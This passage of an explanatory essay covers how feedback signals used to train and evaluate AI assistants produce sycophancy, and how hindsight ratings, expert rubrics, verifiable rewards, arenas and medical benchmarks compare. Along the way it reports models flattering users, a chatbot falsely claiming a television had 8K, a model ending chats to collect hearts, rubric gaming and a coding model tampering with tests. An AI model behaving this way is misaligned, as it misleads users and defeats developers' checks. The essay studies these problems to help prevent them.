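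OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A made-up example shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the candid one. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal has 20%, the candid answer scores 0.4 points higher overall. With β at 0.5, training then reduces flattery from 30% of answers to 16%. If the primary signal's weight is only 60% and both signals score the answers as before, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, and flattery rises from 30% to 39%.

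OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. A model trained partly on ratings was likely to do well in a trial that measured ratings, whether or not it had become more useful.

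In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the fuller account, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. *Position* similarly argues that preference labels which reward affirmation teach models to confuse supporting a person with endorsing their beliefs.

The episode is evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a widely used product, but it doesn't establish how much they contributed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. It had simultaneously changed how the model used memory and recent information, and it didn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes.

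### Which stage of training produces sycophancy

Researchers can separate such effects more easily in open models, whose developers release a copy after each stage of training. After learning to predict text, a model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate example answers. Preference training comes next, and some developers add a last stage with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as software tests.

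Two groups studied the same model, OLMo 3 7B, and reached different conclusions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) concludes that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that preference training more than doubled the rate at which the model gave in to users. The first three rows below come from Yang and colleagues, and the last from Blank and colleagues.

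| What counts as sycophancy | Text prediction only | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct maths or medical answer after rebuttals | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Sparing the user's feelings when giving advice | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Dropping a correct multiple-choice answer after a short challenge | Not reported | 12% | 32% | About the same |

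The choice of test probably explains much of the disagreement. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, which already got the fine-tuned model to change its answer most of the time. Blank and colleagues used short challenges such as "Are you sure?", which the fine-tuned model usually resisted, so preference training had more room to make a difference.

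Yang and colleagues also tested two other small models, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. OLMo 3's largest rise after fine-tuning was 11.7 points, on opinions. It came in the final stage, where the rewards didn't depend on anyone's approval.

Blank and colleagues' result doesn't point to human preferences as the cause either. In about half of OLMo 3's preference data, the "preferred" answer came from a large model and the "rejected" one from a much smaller model, and no person chose between them. The large model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on this half alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate fell to 0.6%.

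The data contained almost no conversations in which a user challenged an answer, and the preferred answers agreed with users no more often than the rejected ones. Removing the 60,000 comparisons that seemed most closely linked to the behaviour didn't reduce it. The model had apparently picked up the larger model's habits from slight differences spread across the whole dataset. Tülu 3, whose comparisons drew on a mix of models, became slightly less sycophantic on the same test after preference training.

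In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) studied three sets of human comparisons to see whether people prefer agreeable answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The gap was often largest when the user was right. But in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, it was 23.4 points when users made mistaken moral claims. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer in such cases.

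These figures weaken the idea that people generally want flattery, but even a slight preference for it could still do harm. If raters choose a flattering answer over a candid one 55% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices scores the flattering answer about 0.2 points higher. With β at 0.1, that difference is enough to raise flattery from 30% to 76%, the same increase that a one-point difference produced with β at 0.5. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the human comparisons, so they couldn't see whether this would happen.

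The researchers trained a model on scores from an AI judge and found that a developer's instructions can also encourage agreement. One set of instructions, meant to promote social harmony, told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Across 20 values such as supportiveness and empathy, models trained to show the value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show its opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Among 20 values chosen at random, some increased it and others reduced it.

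Models can become more likely to agree with a user without further training. Placing a short profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models.

Researchers also disagree about models that have only learned to predict text. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that such models generally gave in much less than their later versions. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that studies have been measuring two different behaviours. A claim placed before the question swayed every text-prediction model they tested, and a professor's claim had more effect than an unreliable stranger's. Dropping an answer because the user objects came mostly from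 later training. This behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then increased it in OLMo 2 but reduced it in Tülu 3.

Yao and colleagues add that counting changed answers can mislead. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim shifts it by more than its original answer's lead. If the claim shifts two models by 2 points each, the one with a 1-point lead will switch and the one with a 3-point lead won't, even though the claim influenced both equally. Later training widens these leads, so models can look more independent even when the user's claim influences them just as much.

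This explanation doesn't fully resolve a conflict between two studies. Yang and colleagues found that all three of their text-prediction models often dropped correct answers in conversation, while the text-prediction models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept theirs. Yang and colleagues used stronger rebuttals, and models at this stage often produce malformed replies, which makes their behaviour hard to score.

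Human approval may also have influenced fine-tuning, even though that stage doesn't appear to use it, because many of the example answers come from more advanced models that have already gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence, so sycophancy that appears during fine-tuning could still come from people's ratings of another model. The evidence supports checking every stage of training, since an assistant may remain sycophantic after its developer stops using thumbs-up ratings.

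### Training an assistant to amuse

When a model is trained to tell jokes, training can exploit only the reporting gap, which is the difference between whether a user gives a thumbs-up and whether the joke amused them. But training harder for thumbs-ups can still leave people less amused.

One reason is that some people click more than others. Suppose 800 users prefer dry jokes and 200 prefer puns, and everyone enjoys the kind they prefer. If 2% of the first group and 20% of the second ever click the thumbs-up button, dry jokes earn 16 thumbs-ups and puns earn 40. A developer who rewards the number of thumbs-ups will train the assistant to tell puns, and most of its users will enjoy it less than before. The penalty for drift slows this change but doesn't alter its direction.

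An accurate rating of one answer can also be misleading about how people will react when the assistant behaves that way all the time. People may sincerely like a compliment and still tire of an assistant that compliments everything. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI said that sycophantic conversations can be uncomfortable and unsettling, so the extra agreeableness could fail even to please people.

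The same can happen with a good joke. Suppose an assistant knows 100 jokes and at first tells them equally often. The penguin joke scores 1 point higher than the others because people hearing it for the first time like it best. With β at 0.5, the trained assistant tells it about 7% of the time. With β at 0.1, it tells it more than 99% of the time, including to the man on the train, who has already heard it.

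## Which training signal suits which kind of task

A developer who wants to avoid these results can train less hard or train on a different signal. A thumbs-up depends entirely on whether someone likes the answer, a software test doesn't depend on that at all, and delayed ratings, ratings given in hindsight and expert-written criteria depend on it partly.

### User reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained on the hearts that ordinary users can add to replies from its Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict the chance that a reply would receive one. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in how often people left hearts.

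The researchers then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model, combining the reward based on hearts with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that came from annotators' judgments. They kept the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
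|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise took hearts from about 10 per 10,000 replies to about 13. Some of the increase may have come from farewells. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The most heavily trained version began ending conversations for no reason, and repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that wasn't. A heart on a farewell may express thanks for the whole conversation, and saying goodbye sooner doesn't give the user more reason to be thankful.

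Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. For playful chat, a heart is roughly the right measure of success. But the reward model distinguished poorly between factual and non-factual replies, and it gave lower scores to justified refusals. Han and colleagues recommend using the reward model to approve new versions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety.

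Reactions can be much more informative when users are experts and explain what went wrong. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models, describes training on conversations between the company's senior software engineers and a coding assistant. A language model labelled each engineer's message by what it implied about the work just done. "No, revert it" counted as disapproval, while accepting the work and adding a new requirement could count as approval. After the opening requests, 20% of messages were negative and only 3.5% were positive, so a system that counted only praise would have missed most of the information.

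The team trained a model to make approved work more likely and rejected work less likely. It solved 59.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, compared with 54.2% for a model trained on the same conversations without the labels. In a related experiment, deleting the rejected work from the training data made results worse, apparently because the model could still learn from much of it. Software tests scored the benchmark, so the gain wasn't just in approval. The engineers knew what they had asked for and could run the code, so their complaints are far better evidence than a heart reaction.

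### Satisfaction and outcomes later on

A later signal, such as whether the user returns, can catch faults that take time to appear. Han and colleagues found that when the share of replies that received hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-ups went with 5% higher odds. But users who were going to stay anyway may be friendlier from the start. The researchers also warn that it is much harder to predict return visits than hearts from particular replies.

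Recommendation systems have faced this problem for longer. *GenRec* (2026), which describes a system at Netflix, reports that long-term measures are noisy and slow to arrive, so the company trains on substitutes that have correlated with long-term satisfaction in past data. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) defines the ideal reward for recommending images as whether the user returns and does something within a set time. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) includes the length of the interaction among its measures of success.

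Someone who keeps watching films probably likes them. Repeat use is weaker evidence that someone likes an assistant, since a person whose problem is solved may have no reason to return.

*Position*, which calls for models optimised for users' well-being, proposes measuring outcomes such as regret and progress towards goals instead. Its example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Telling her that he is probably just busy may be reasonable once. Over several weeks, the same answer can delay an honest look at the situation, though no rating of a single reply would penalise it. The paper describes three possible signals, in order of cost:

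- Scores for features of single replies that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. Researchers would still have to check that these features predict the outcomes that matter.
- A model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out, with the prediction used as a reward.
- Comparisons of whole conversations according to whether people later felt clearer or regretted them. Somebody has to collect these outcomes over time.

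The most obvious difficulty is delay, since a developer may have replaced the model before the answers arrive. A harder problem is working out what caused the outcome. If the user is happier after six weeks, the cause could be any of forty conversations, a friend, or a phone call from the man. Randomly assigning people to two versions of an assistant would show which did better on average, but detecting a difference as small as 0.05 standard deviations, with the conventional 80% chance of success, takes about 6,300 respondents per version. Even then, nobody would know which replies caused the difference.

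Follow-ups also require the developer to keep a record linking a person to a private conversation. *Position* replies that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little data as possible, and that engagement metrics already influence people's lives without any such check. But volunteers may be doing better or worse than other users. The paper sensibly suggests using follow-ups for evaluation first, and for training only once researchers have validated them.

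It proposes all this for an optional mode, and treats immediate preference as a reasonable objective for coding and looking things up. This overrates immediate preference, because programmers can trust insecure code and readers can like a false answer.

### Ratings given in hindsight

Simulating the outcome avoids the wait. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It addresses a weakness in any rating that people give before they have acted on advice. To rate the advice, they have to forecast how it will turn out, and their forecast depends partly on what the assistant has just told them. With U standing for how well things go for the user, the two kinds of rating aim at different quantities:

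immediate rating: expected U, given what the user believes after the conversation

hindsight rating: expected U, given the facts and what the user decided to do

An assistant can raise a user's immediate rating by giving better advice or by making her too optimistic. Making her too optimistic does not raise her hindsight rating, and lowers it if she acts on the false hope.

Liang and colleagues tested this mainly in a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with one particular feature and chooses among three. The shop's chatbot can see a table of prices and eight features for each product, some of them unspecified, but the customer has to ask. Her utility depends on what she does:

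- If she buys nothing, it is 0.
- If she buys a product without the feature she needs, it is −1.
- If she buys a suitable product, it is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

In one case, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. Televisions A and C both had 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. B cost $1,010, but the table didn't list its resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told her that B had 8K and was the cheapest, so she bought it. If B counts as unsuitable, her utility was −1. Buying C would have given her 1,438/1,438, or 1, and buying A 1,438/1,860, or 0.77. Even buying nothing would have been better than following the advice. But when she rated the chatbot, she believed she had found an 8K television for $428 less than an honest chatbot could have offered.

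The incentive to lie is clearest when no television has 8K.

| What the chatbot tells her | What she does | Utility she expects when she rates the chat | Utility she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them has 8K | Leaves | 0 | 0 |
| The cheapest one has 8K | Buys it | 1 | −1 |

Rewarding expected utility gives the lie a 1-point advantage, while rewarding actual utility gives it a 1-point disadvantage. With β at 0.5, a chatbot that starts by lying 10% of the time would end up lying 45% of the time if trained on expected utility and 1.5% if trained on actual utility.

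Hindsight simulation gets closer to the actual utility in three steps:

1. A customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy.
2. A world model, meaning a model that predicts what happens next, simulates the result, such as finding that the television doesn't have 8K. It uses the facts about the product and not the chatbot's claims.
3. The customer gives feedback after seeing the result.

The world model may make mistakes, but nothing the chatbot tells the customer can cause them. In one test, Liang and colleagues used the small model they were training as its own world model. Average utility ended at 0.12, compared with 0.18 when a much larger model simulated the results.

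Llama 3.1 70B simulated all the training feedback. It played the customer, predicted the results and chose between the service at two shops, producing 10,000 comparisons. After reinforcement learning on immediate feedback, a Llama 2 7B chatbot had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71, worse than if they had bought nothing. With hindsight feedback, the average rating was 0.41 and utility was 0.18. Direct preference optimization gave similar results, with utility of −0.51 for immediate feedback and 0.18 for hindsight. The pattern also held for restaurant recommendations and advice on choosing courses.

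The researchers then gave each of 200 people one of ten shopping scenarios and one of two Llama 3 8B chatbots. Participants asked questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers used returns to measure regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
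|---|---|---|
| Rating before the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots about equally until they learned what they had bought, so a developer who collected only the earlier ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The study is limited because participants read prewritten replies, spent no money and shopped for features that the researchers had assigned them. In a separate check on the simulated customers, the model chose the same shop as a majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios. That is reassuring about shopping for a single feature, but simulating how a woman's sister will respond to an angry letter would be much harder.

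Hindsight feedback can also miss errors that the outcome doesn't reveal. One customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained on hindsight feedback told her that only the $950 one did. She bought it, so her utility was 770/950, or 0.81. She could not have learned that the cheaper model also had adjustable racks by seeing that hers did.

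The bakery owner's contract raises a similar problem. A simulation would expose the bad clause only if it included a late delivery and a court that refused to enforce the clause. Someone still has to supply the correct law, because if the world model wrongly predicted that local courts would enforce the clause, training would favour it even though the assistant hadn't caused the mistake.

### Criteria written by experts

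To help train a model to draft contracts, a lawyer could list the criteria for a good contract. A language model then checks each draft against this list, usually called a rubric. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each criterion a weight. In one version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria that an answer meets divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

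A made-up list for a reply about back pain, using their weights, might be:

- Essential (1.0): tells him to get emergency care if he goes numb between the legs.
- Important (0.7): explains that most new back pain eases within weeks.
- Optional (0.3): suggests gentle movement.
- Pitfall (0.9): avoids promising that he doesn't have cancer.

A reply that meets every criterion except the optional one scores 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. A reply scores 0.7/2.9, or 0.24, if it promises the user that he is healthy and adds only that back pain usually eases, no matter how much he likes it.

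Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model in several ways and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. The model scored 23.9% when a judge had rated each training answer as a whole. When the judge had used criteria, it scored 34.8% if people had written them, 35.9% if an AI had written them from a reference answer, and 32.0% if an AI had written them without one. So an expert needn't write every list of criteria, but an AI writing one still needs a source for the relevant knowledge. In the runs with criteria, the judge read the list and chose an overall score, which worked better than combining the criteria using fixed weights.

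Models can exploit criteria too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger AI judges check the grading. With a weak grader, all three judges at first rejected 39% of the medical criteria that the model newly appeared to satisfy, and that share rose to 65% during training. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

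But even with the better grader, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions, while judges without the criteria preferred the original model's on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the weight in the criteria went to including something, and under 9% went to getting facts right or leaving things out. More penalties for false or irrelevant statements might help, though Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

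Training against a list of criteria can produce a counterpart to flattery. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the criteria even when the derivation or explanation they required was missing. *RubricArmor* (2026) discusses hiding a random part of the list at each training step as one remedy, and itself proposes repairing faulty lists before training starts.

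Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about weak graders in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. On medical, legal and financial tasks, training with an inexpensive grader produced scores averaging one point out of 100 below those from the best grader tested. The inexpensive grader cost an estimated 98.8% less than grading with the leading models that scored the final answers. However, a very weak grader left one small model worse than before training. The final scores were also based on the same kind of criteria as the training, so they wouldn't show harm that the criteria overlook. If both studies are right, a developer with a limited budget should probably improve the criteria before paying for a much better grader.

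### Verifiable rewards

When a program can check the answer, training doesn't need to rely on user approval. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable whenever possible. A program scores the same answer the same way every time, using very little compute, whereas a learned reward model is an approximation with flaws that the model being trained can learn to exploit. Verifiable rewards suit calculations, much of programming and simple requirements such as a word limit, but not most open-ended help.

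Models can still game tests. The Qwen Team trained a model to repair real software and found that it sometimes passed by looking up the original fix or tampering with the tests. Across three benchmarks, it solved an average of 40.2% of problems honestly and another 28.6% with such shortcuts. When the team monitored the model's actions during training and penalised shortcuts, honest solutions rose to 60.5% and shortcut solutions fell to 0.6%. The team had to keep updating the monitor because the model found new shortcuts as it improved.

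A test can also be wrong. In one collection, some tests checked for features the instructions never mentioned, and some required the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. Even a sound test covers only what its author thought of, so a login page can pass every test and still let in an attacker. Appearance needs another kind of check. When a judge scored web pages from code and screenshots, models learned to write longer code to get higher scores. A judge that watched a program click through the finished page didn't reward the extra length.

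### Choosing signals for a comforting message

Training a model to answer the man who asks for something comforting about his back pain requires several of these signals at once. Coyne's advice that annotators judge separable dimensions separately also applies to rewards.

| Dimension of the reply | Suitable signal | How the signal could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it comforts him | His own rating, straight away and again the next day | He may not leave one, or may reward a false promise |
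| Whether it is as short as he asked | A word count | A short reply may omit a warning sign |
| Whether its claims about back pain are true | Doctors' criteria, with penalties for false claims | A weak grader may credit vague statements |
| Whether it tells him when to seek care | Doctors' criteria and simulated patients | The assistant may fill every reply with warnings |
| Whether he is glad of it later | A voluntary follow-up | His back will probably improve whatever the reply said |

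Simulated patients are useful because dangerous cases are rare. A developer who followed up with a thousand real users might not find one with compressed nerves. In a simulation, the developer could give a hundred out of a thousand patients compressed nerves and see which replies got them to go to hospital.

For the penguin joke, the user's rating is nearly enough as a training signal, preferably adjusted for how readily each user clicks. For the contract, the signal should come mainly from a lawyer's criteria and simulated disputes. The baker's reactions show whether the draft contains the terms she wanted.

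### Combining separate rewards

Using a separate reward model for each dimension doesn't guarantee that every reply gets a score on every dimension. In Meta's experiment, each reward model had its own set of prompts. If a developer did the same and put the message about back pain in the set for hearts, the reward for the reply would include no penalty for a false promise. It is safer to score each reply on every dimension that matters for it.

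The stated weights can also differ from the influence each score actually has. If comfort scores typically differ by 4 points between replies and accuracy scores by only 1, equal weights give comfort four times as much influence on which reply ranks higher. A developer can correct for this by rescaling the scores to a similar spread before weighting them. Han and colleagues chose their weights by trying several and looking at the results, which works only if the developer can recognise a bad result.

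They suggest a stricter rule for future work that would count hearts only if the reply's helpfulness score was high enough. Like a minimum score for advice about back pain, this would keep an empty promise from scoring well just because it is comforting. But if the grader wrongly passed one in twenty such promises, those would receive the full reward for comfort, and training would make them more common.

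### When the system has to guess

The training system has to identify which messages call for doctors' criteria before it can apply them. "Cheer me up, my back is killing me" might come from someone with a dangerous symptom or from someone who is sore after moving a sofa.

Picking the more likely category is a poor rule when one mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose omitting a medical check that someone needs is 50 times as harmful as adding one they don't need. The check is worthwhile whenever the chance that they need it is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. A system that added the check only when a medical interpretation was more likely than not would omit it for many people who needed it.

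Unnecessary checks do some harm too. If the system judged bedtime stories by criteria meant for medical answers, it would probably reward long, thorough stories that bore the child. *C2* (2026) describes a grader that first classifies a list of criteria as helpful or misleading for the request, and ignores a misleading one. That is sensible for a story. For a question about a symptom, a grader that ignored the list could again favor the comforting promise, so a short set of basic medical criteria would be a safer fallback.

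A developer could also ask users what they want. *Position* suggests letting them choose between a concierge that does as they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The system would learn a lot from the man's choice about the tone he prefers. But if he doesn't know that numbness matters, he can't tell the system that his request for comfort is also a medical one.

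## How to evaluate each kind of task

The man with back pain can tell whether a reply comforted him, but not whether it left out a warning he needed. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant has to check for missing warnings some other way. Many public comparisons judge everything by a single ranking built from users' votes.

### What an anonymous vote measures

An arena is a website where a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed AI models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote, so a model's reputation can't affect the vote. Arenas then usually fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. This gives each AI model a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model beats the other. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

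The French government runs an arena called Compar:IA. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, studied 137,293 votes from its French conversations to see which features of an answer went with winning, regardless of which model wrote it. An answer's odds of winning were 11% higher when it had one standard deviation more bold text than the other answer. For a difference of the same size, the odds were 17% higher for the answer with more varied vocabulary and 8% higher for the longer answer.

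These effects are small in any one vote. If two answers would otherwise split the votes evenly, 11% higher odds raise one answer's share from 50% to 52.6%. But a model that always uses bold text gets the advantage in every vote. When the researchers adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

Bold text seems to matter to voters even in subjects where approval is only evidence of success. In an analysis of formatting alone, it was associated with 44% higher odds of winning a vote on legal questions and 36% higher odds on medical ones, compared with 22% overall, although the estimates for single subjects are imprecise. The association was much weaker when people voted after several exchanges with the models. Those people may have read more closely, but they had also chosen to continue, so they may have differed from other voters from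 the start.

The evidence doesn't support using the adjusted ranking to decide which models are really better. For the 38 models that also had scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with those scores. Adjusting for formatting lowered it to 0.70, a difference that could easily be chance, and adjusting for everything lowered it to 0.64. Better models may also organise their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some of the quality along with the decoration. To separate the effect of formatting from that of content, someone would have to vary the formatting while keeping the content the same. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

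Citations are a clearer case, because a citation either supports a claim or doesn't. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), visitors voted on answers from models that search the web. The researchers had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations. Answers with more supporting citations tended to get more votes (a coefficient of 0.285), but so did answers with more irrelevant ones (0.273). Voters apparently rewarded answers that looked well sourced and seldom opened the sources.

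*SciArena* (2025) reports that researchers voting on scientific questions clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed citations, and that length swayed them less than half as much as it swayed Search Arena's voters. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 of these votes in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*. Answers that drew on a wider spread of sources won slightly more often, by 1.8 percentage points per standard deviation, but those with more citations in total won less often, by 3.5 points. The researchers could open the cited papers and knew how to read them. Four AI judges that saw the same answers without the papers gave the spread of sources about three to four times as much weight as the researchers did, so an AI judge isn't a safe substitute for an expert voter.

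A public vote is the right test of which answer the voter enjoyed more, which had a tone she liked, and which came closer to what she was asking for, because she can settle these questions herself. Arenas have an advantage over paid annotation here because the voter also wrote the request. Miroyan and colleagues point out that nobody else knows exactly what she wanted, but they don't treat the winning answer as the correct one. In a small check, experts agreed with users' votes 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

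Even for jokes, the vote has limits. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French data, notes that some voters may not read both answers carefully and that a faster answer may seem better. Visitors may also be there to test models, so someone who asks an arena for a penguin joke may want to see which model is cleverer, unlike the man on the train, who wanted to laugh.

### Testing against a hidden outcome

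To evaluate help with the bakery owner's contract, the evaluator needs to know something the baker doesn't. In a hidden-outcome test, the evaluator prepares tasks whose results can be worked out, and people use the assistant without knowing those results. They decide what to do and rate the help they got. The evaluator then works out how each decision would have turned out.

Volunteers playing the baker could each get a draft contract and decide whether to sign it. A lawyer who hasn't seen their ratings would then work out how much compensation each draft secured for a late delivery under local law. A login page could be tested against attacks that neither the programmer nor the assistant had seen. The simulated shop and the trial with medical scenarios were similar because the researchers knew which television had 8K and which condition fitted the symptoms.

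Such tests can also show why people chose badly. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an ongoing MIT project that separates two kinds of sycophancy: moving an answer away from the facts towards the user's belief, and phrasing it in flattering language. The researchers plan to have people use assistants tuned to different levels of sycophancy, then measure how far their opinions shift and how good their decisions are. If flattery in an accurate answer does no harm, or helps an anxious beginner accept it, a developer would have reason to correct factual errors and leave the tone alone.

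A hidden-outcome test covers only the outcomes its designers thought of, and it is slow because people have to take part. Developers therefore rely more on criteria that experts write in advance.

### Expert criteria in a medical benchmark

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical test of this kind, similar to HealthBench but newer. For the test, 141 doctors produced 2,500 cases across 36 specialties, and a second doctor reviewed each one. Every case has 30 yes-or-no criteria. Some are general, such as communicating clearly, and others concern the particular patient, such as naming the right drug and dose.

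A grader sees the case, the answer and one criterion at a time, and marks the criterion as met or not met. The simplest score is the percentage met. But an answer can collect points for politeness and disclaimers while missing the diagnosis, so the main score gives no credit below ten criteria:

score for a case = max(0, criteria met − 9) / 21

An answer that meets nine criteria scores 0, one that meets ten scores about 5%, and one that meets 20 scores 52%. The best of the 11 models tested, GPT-5.2, met 52.1% of the criteria, but its main score was only 32.9%. On average, the models met 60% of the general criteria and 39% of the patient-specific ones. In one case, a cancer patient on immunotherapy probably had lung inflammation caused by the treatment. Every model left out the same tests and management steps, and a patient reading any of the answers would have had no way to notice.

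The threshold of ten came from doctors' own answers to 285 of the cases, which met an average of 10.2 criteria, or 34%, when other doctors marked them. The models met more criteria, even though the main AI grader was stricter than the doctors who marked by hand. This may reflect the criteria more than the models' ability. A doctor writes only what seems necessary, while a list of 30 items gives higher scores to answers that mention everything, as Mahmoud and colleagues found when they trained models on such lists. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that each criterion counts equally, so leaving out an emergency warning lowers the score by the same amount as leaving out a minor courtesy.

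To check how far the marks could be trusted, two separate groups of doctors marked the same answers, making 82,500 decisions each. The researchers measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to agreement on the criteria that were met and on those that weren't. A score of 1 is perfect. The doctors' average was 0.77, and GPT-5.1, the main AI grader, agreed with the two groups almost as well, at 0.78 and 0.74.

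But GPT-5.1 marked only 37% of the criteria as met, compared with 51% and 54% for the doctors. A developer who switched from doctors to GPT-5.1 would see every model's score fall sharply, even if the models hadn't changed. Comparing versions therefore requires the same grader throughout, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing which grader produced it. Rankings may depend less on the grader, since GPT-5.1 and a smaller AI grader trained on doctors' marks agreed on four of the top five models.

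Doctors disagreed most about answers that sounded sensible but left something important unstated. If a reply tells the man with back pain to see someone "if things get worse", one doctor might accept that as a warning about emergencies, while another would insist that it mention numbness. Rewriting the criterion to name the symptom would settle the disagreement and make the test more useful to the man.

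High agreement can also be misleading, because graders will often agree by chance when most answers are wrong. If 90% of answers are wrong and two graders each mark a random 90% as wrong, they will agree on about 82% of the answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) found that where a model's answers were mostly wrong, doctors agreed often, but their agreement was much lower after a correction for chance. It advises against relying on a single statistic.

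Breaking a judgement into criteria seems to help automated graders. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the scores of a grader that worked through criteria had a correlation of 0.54 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.26 for an AI judge without criteria. On individual criteria, the grader's macro-F1 was 0.76, against 0.89 between human raters, so doctors should still check a sample of its grades.

### Asking the same people again

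The widower is the person to ask whether he enjoys his evening conversations, because no doctor's list can show it. A developer would learn much more from asking him four questions at different times than from a single thumbs-up.

| Measure | What to ask the widower | What it adds to a thumbs-up |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction now | How much did you enjoy tonight's conversation, from 0 to 10? | It covers people who never click, if the developer asks a random sample, and shows how much they enjoyed it |
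| Satisfaction weeks later | The same question after six weeks | It shows whether the pleasure lasts once the novelty has gone |
| Regret | Do you wish you had spent some of that time differently? | It takes account of what he gave up, such as his card game |
| Endorsement on reflection | Here is how much you used it last month. Would you choose the same again? | It covers the habit as a whole, which he never rated |

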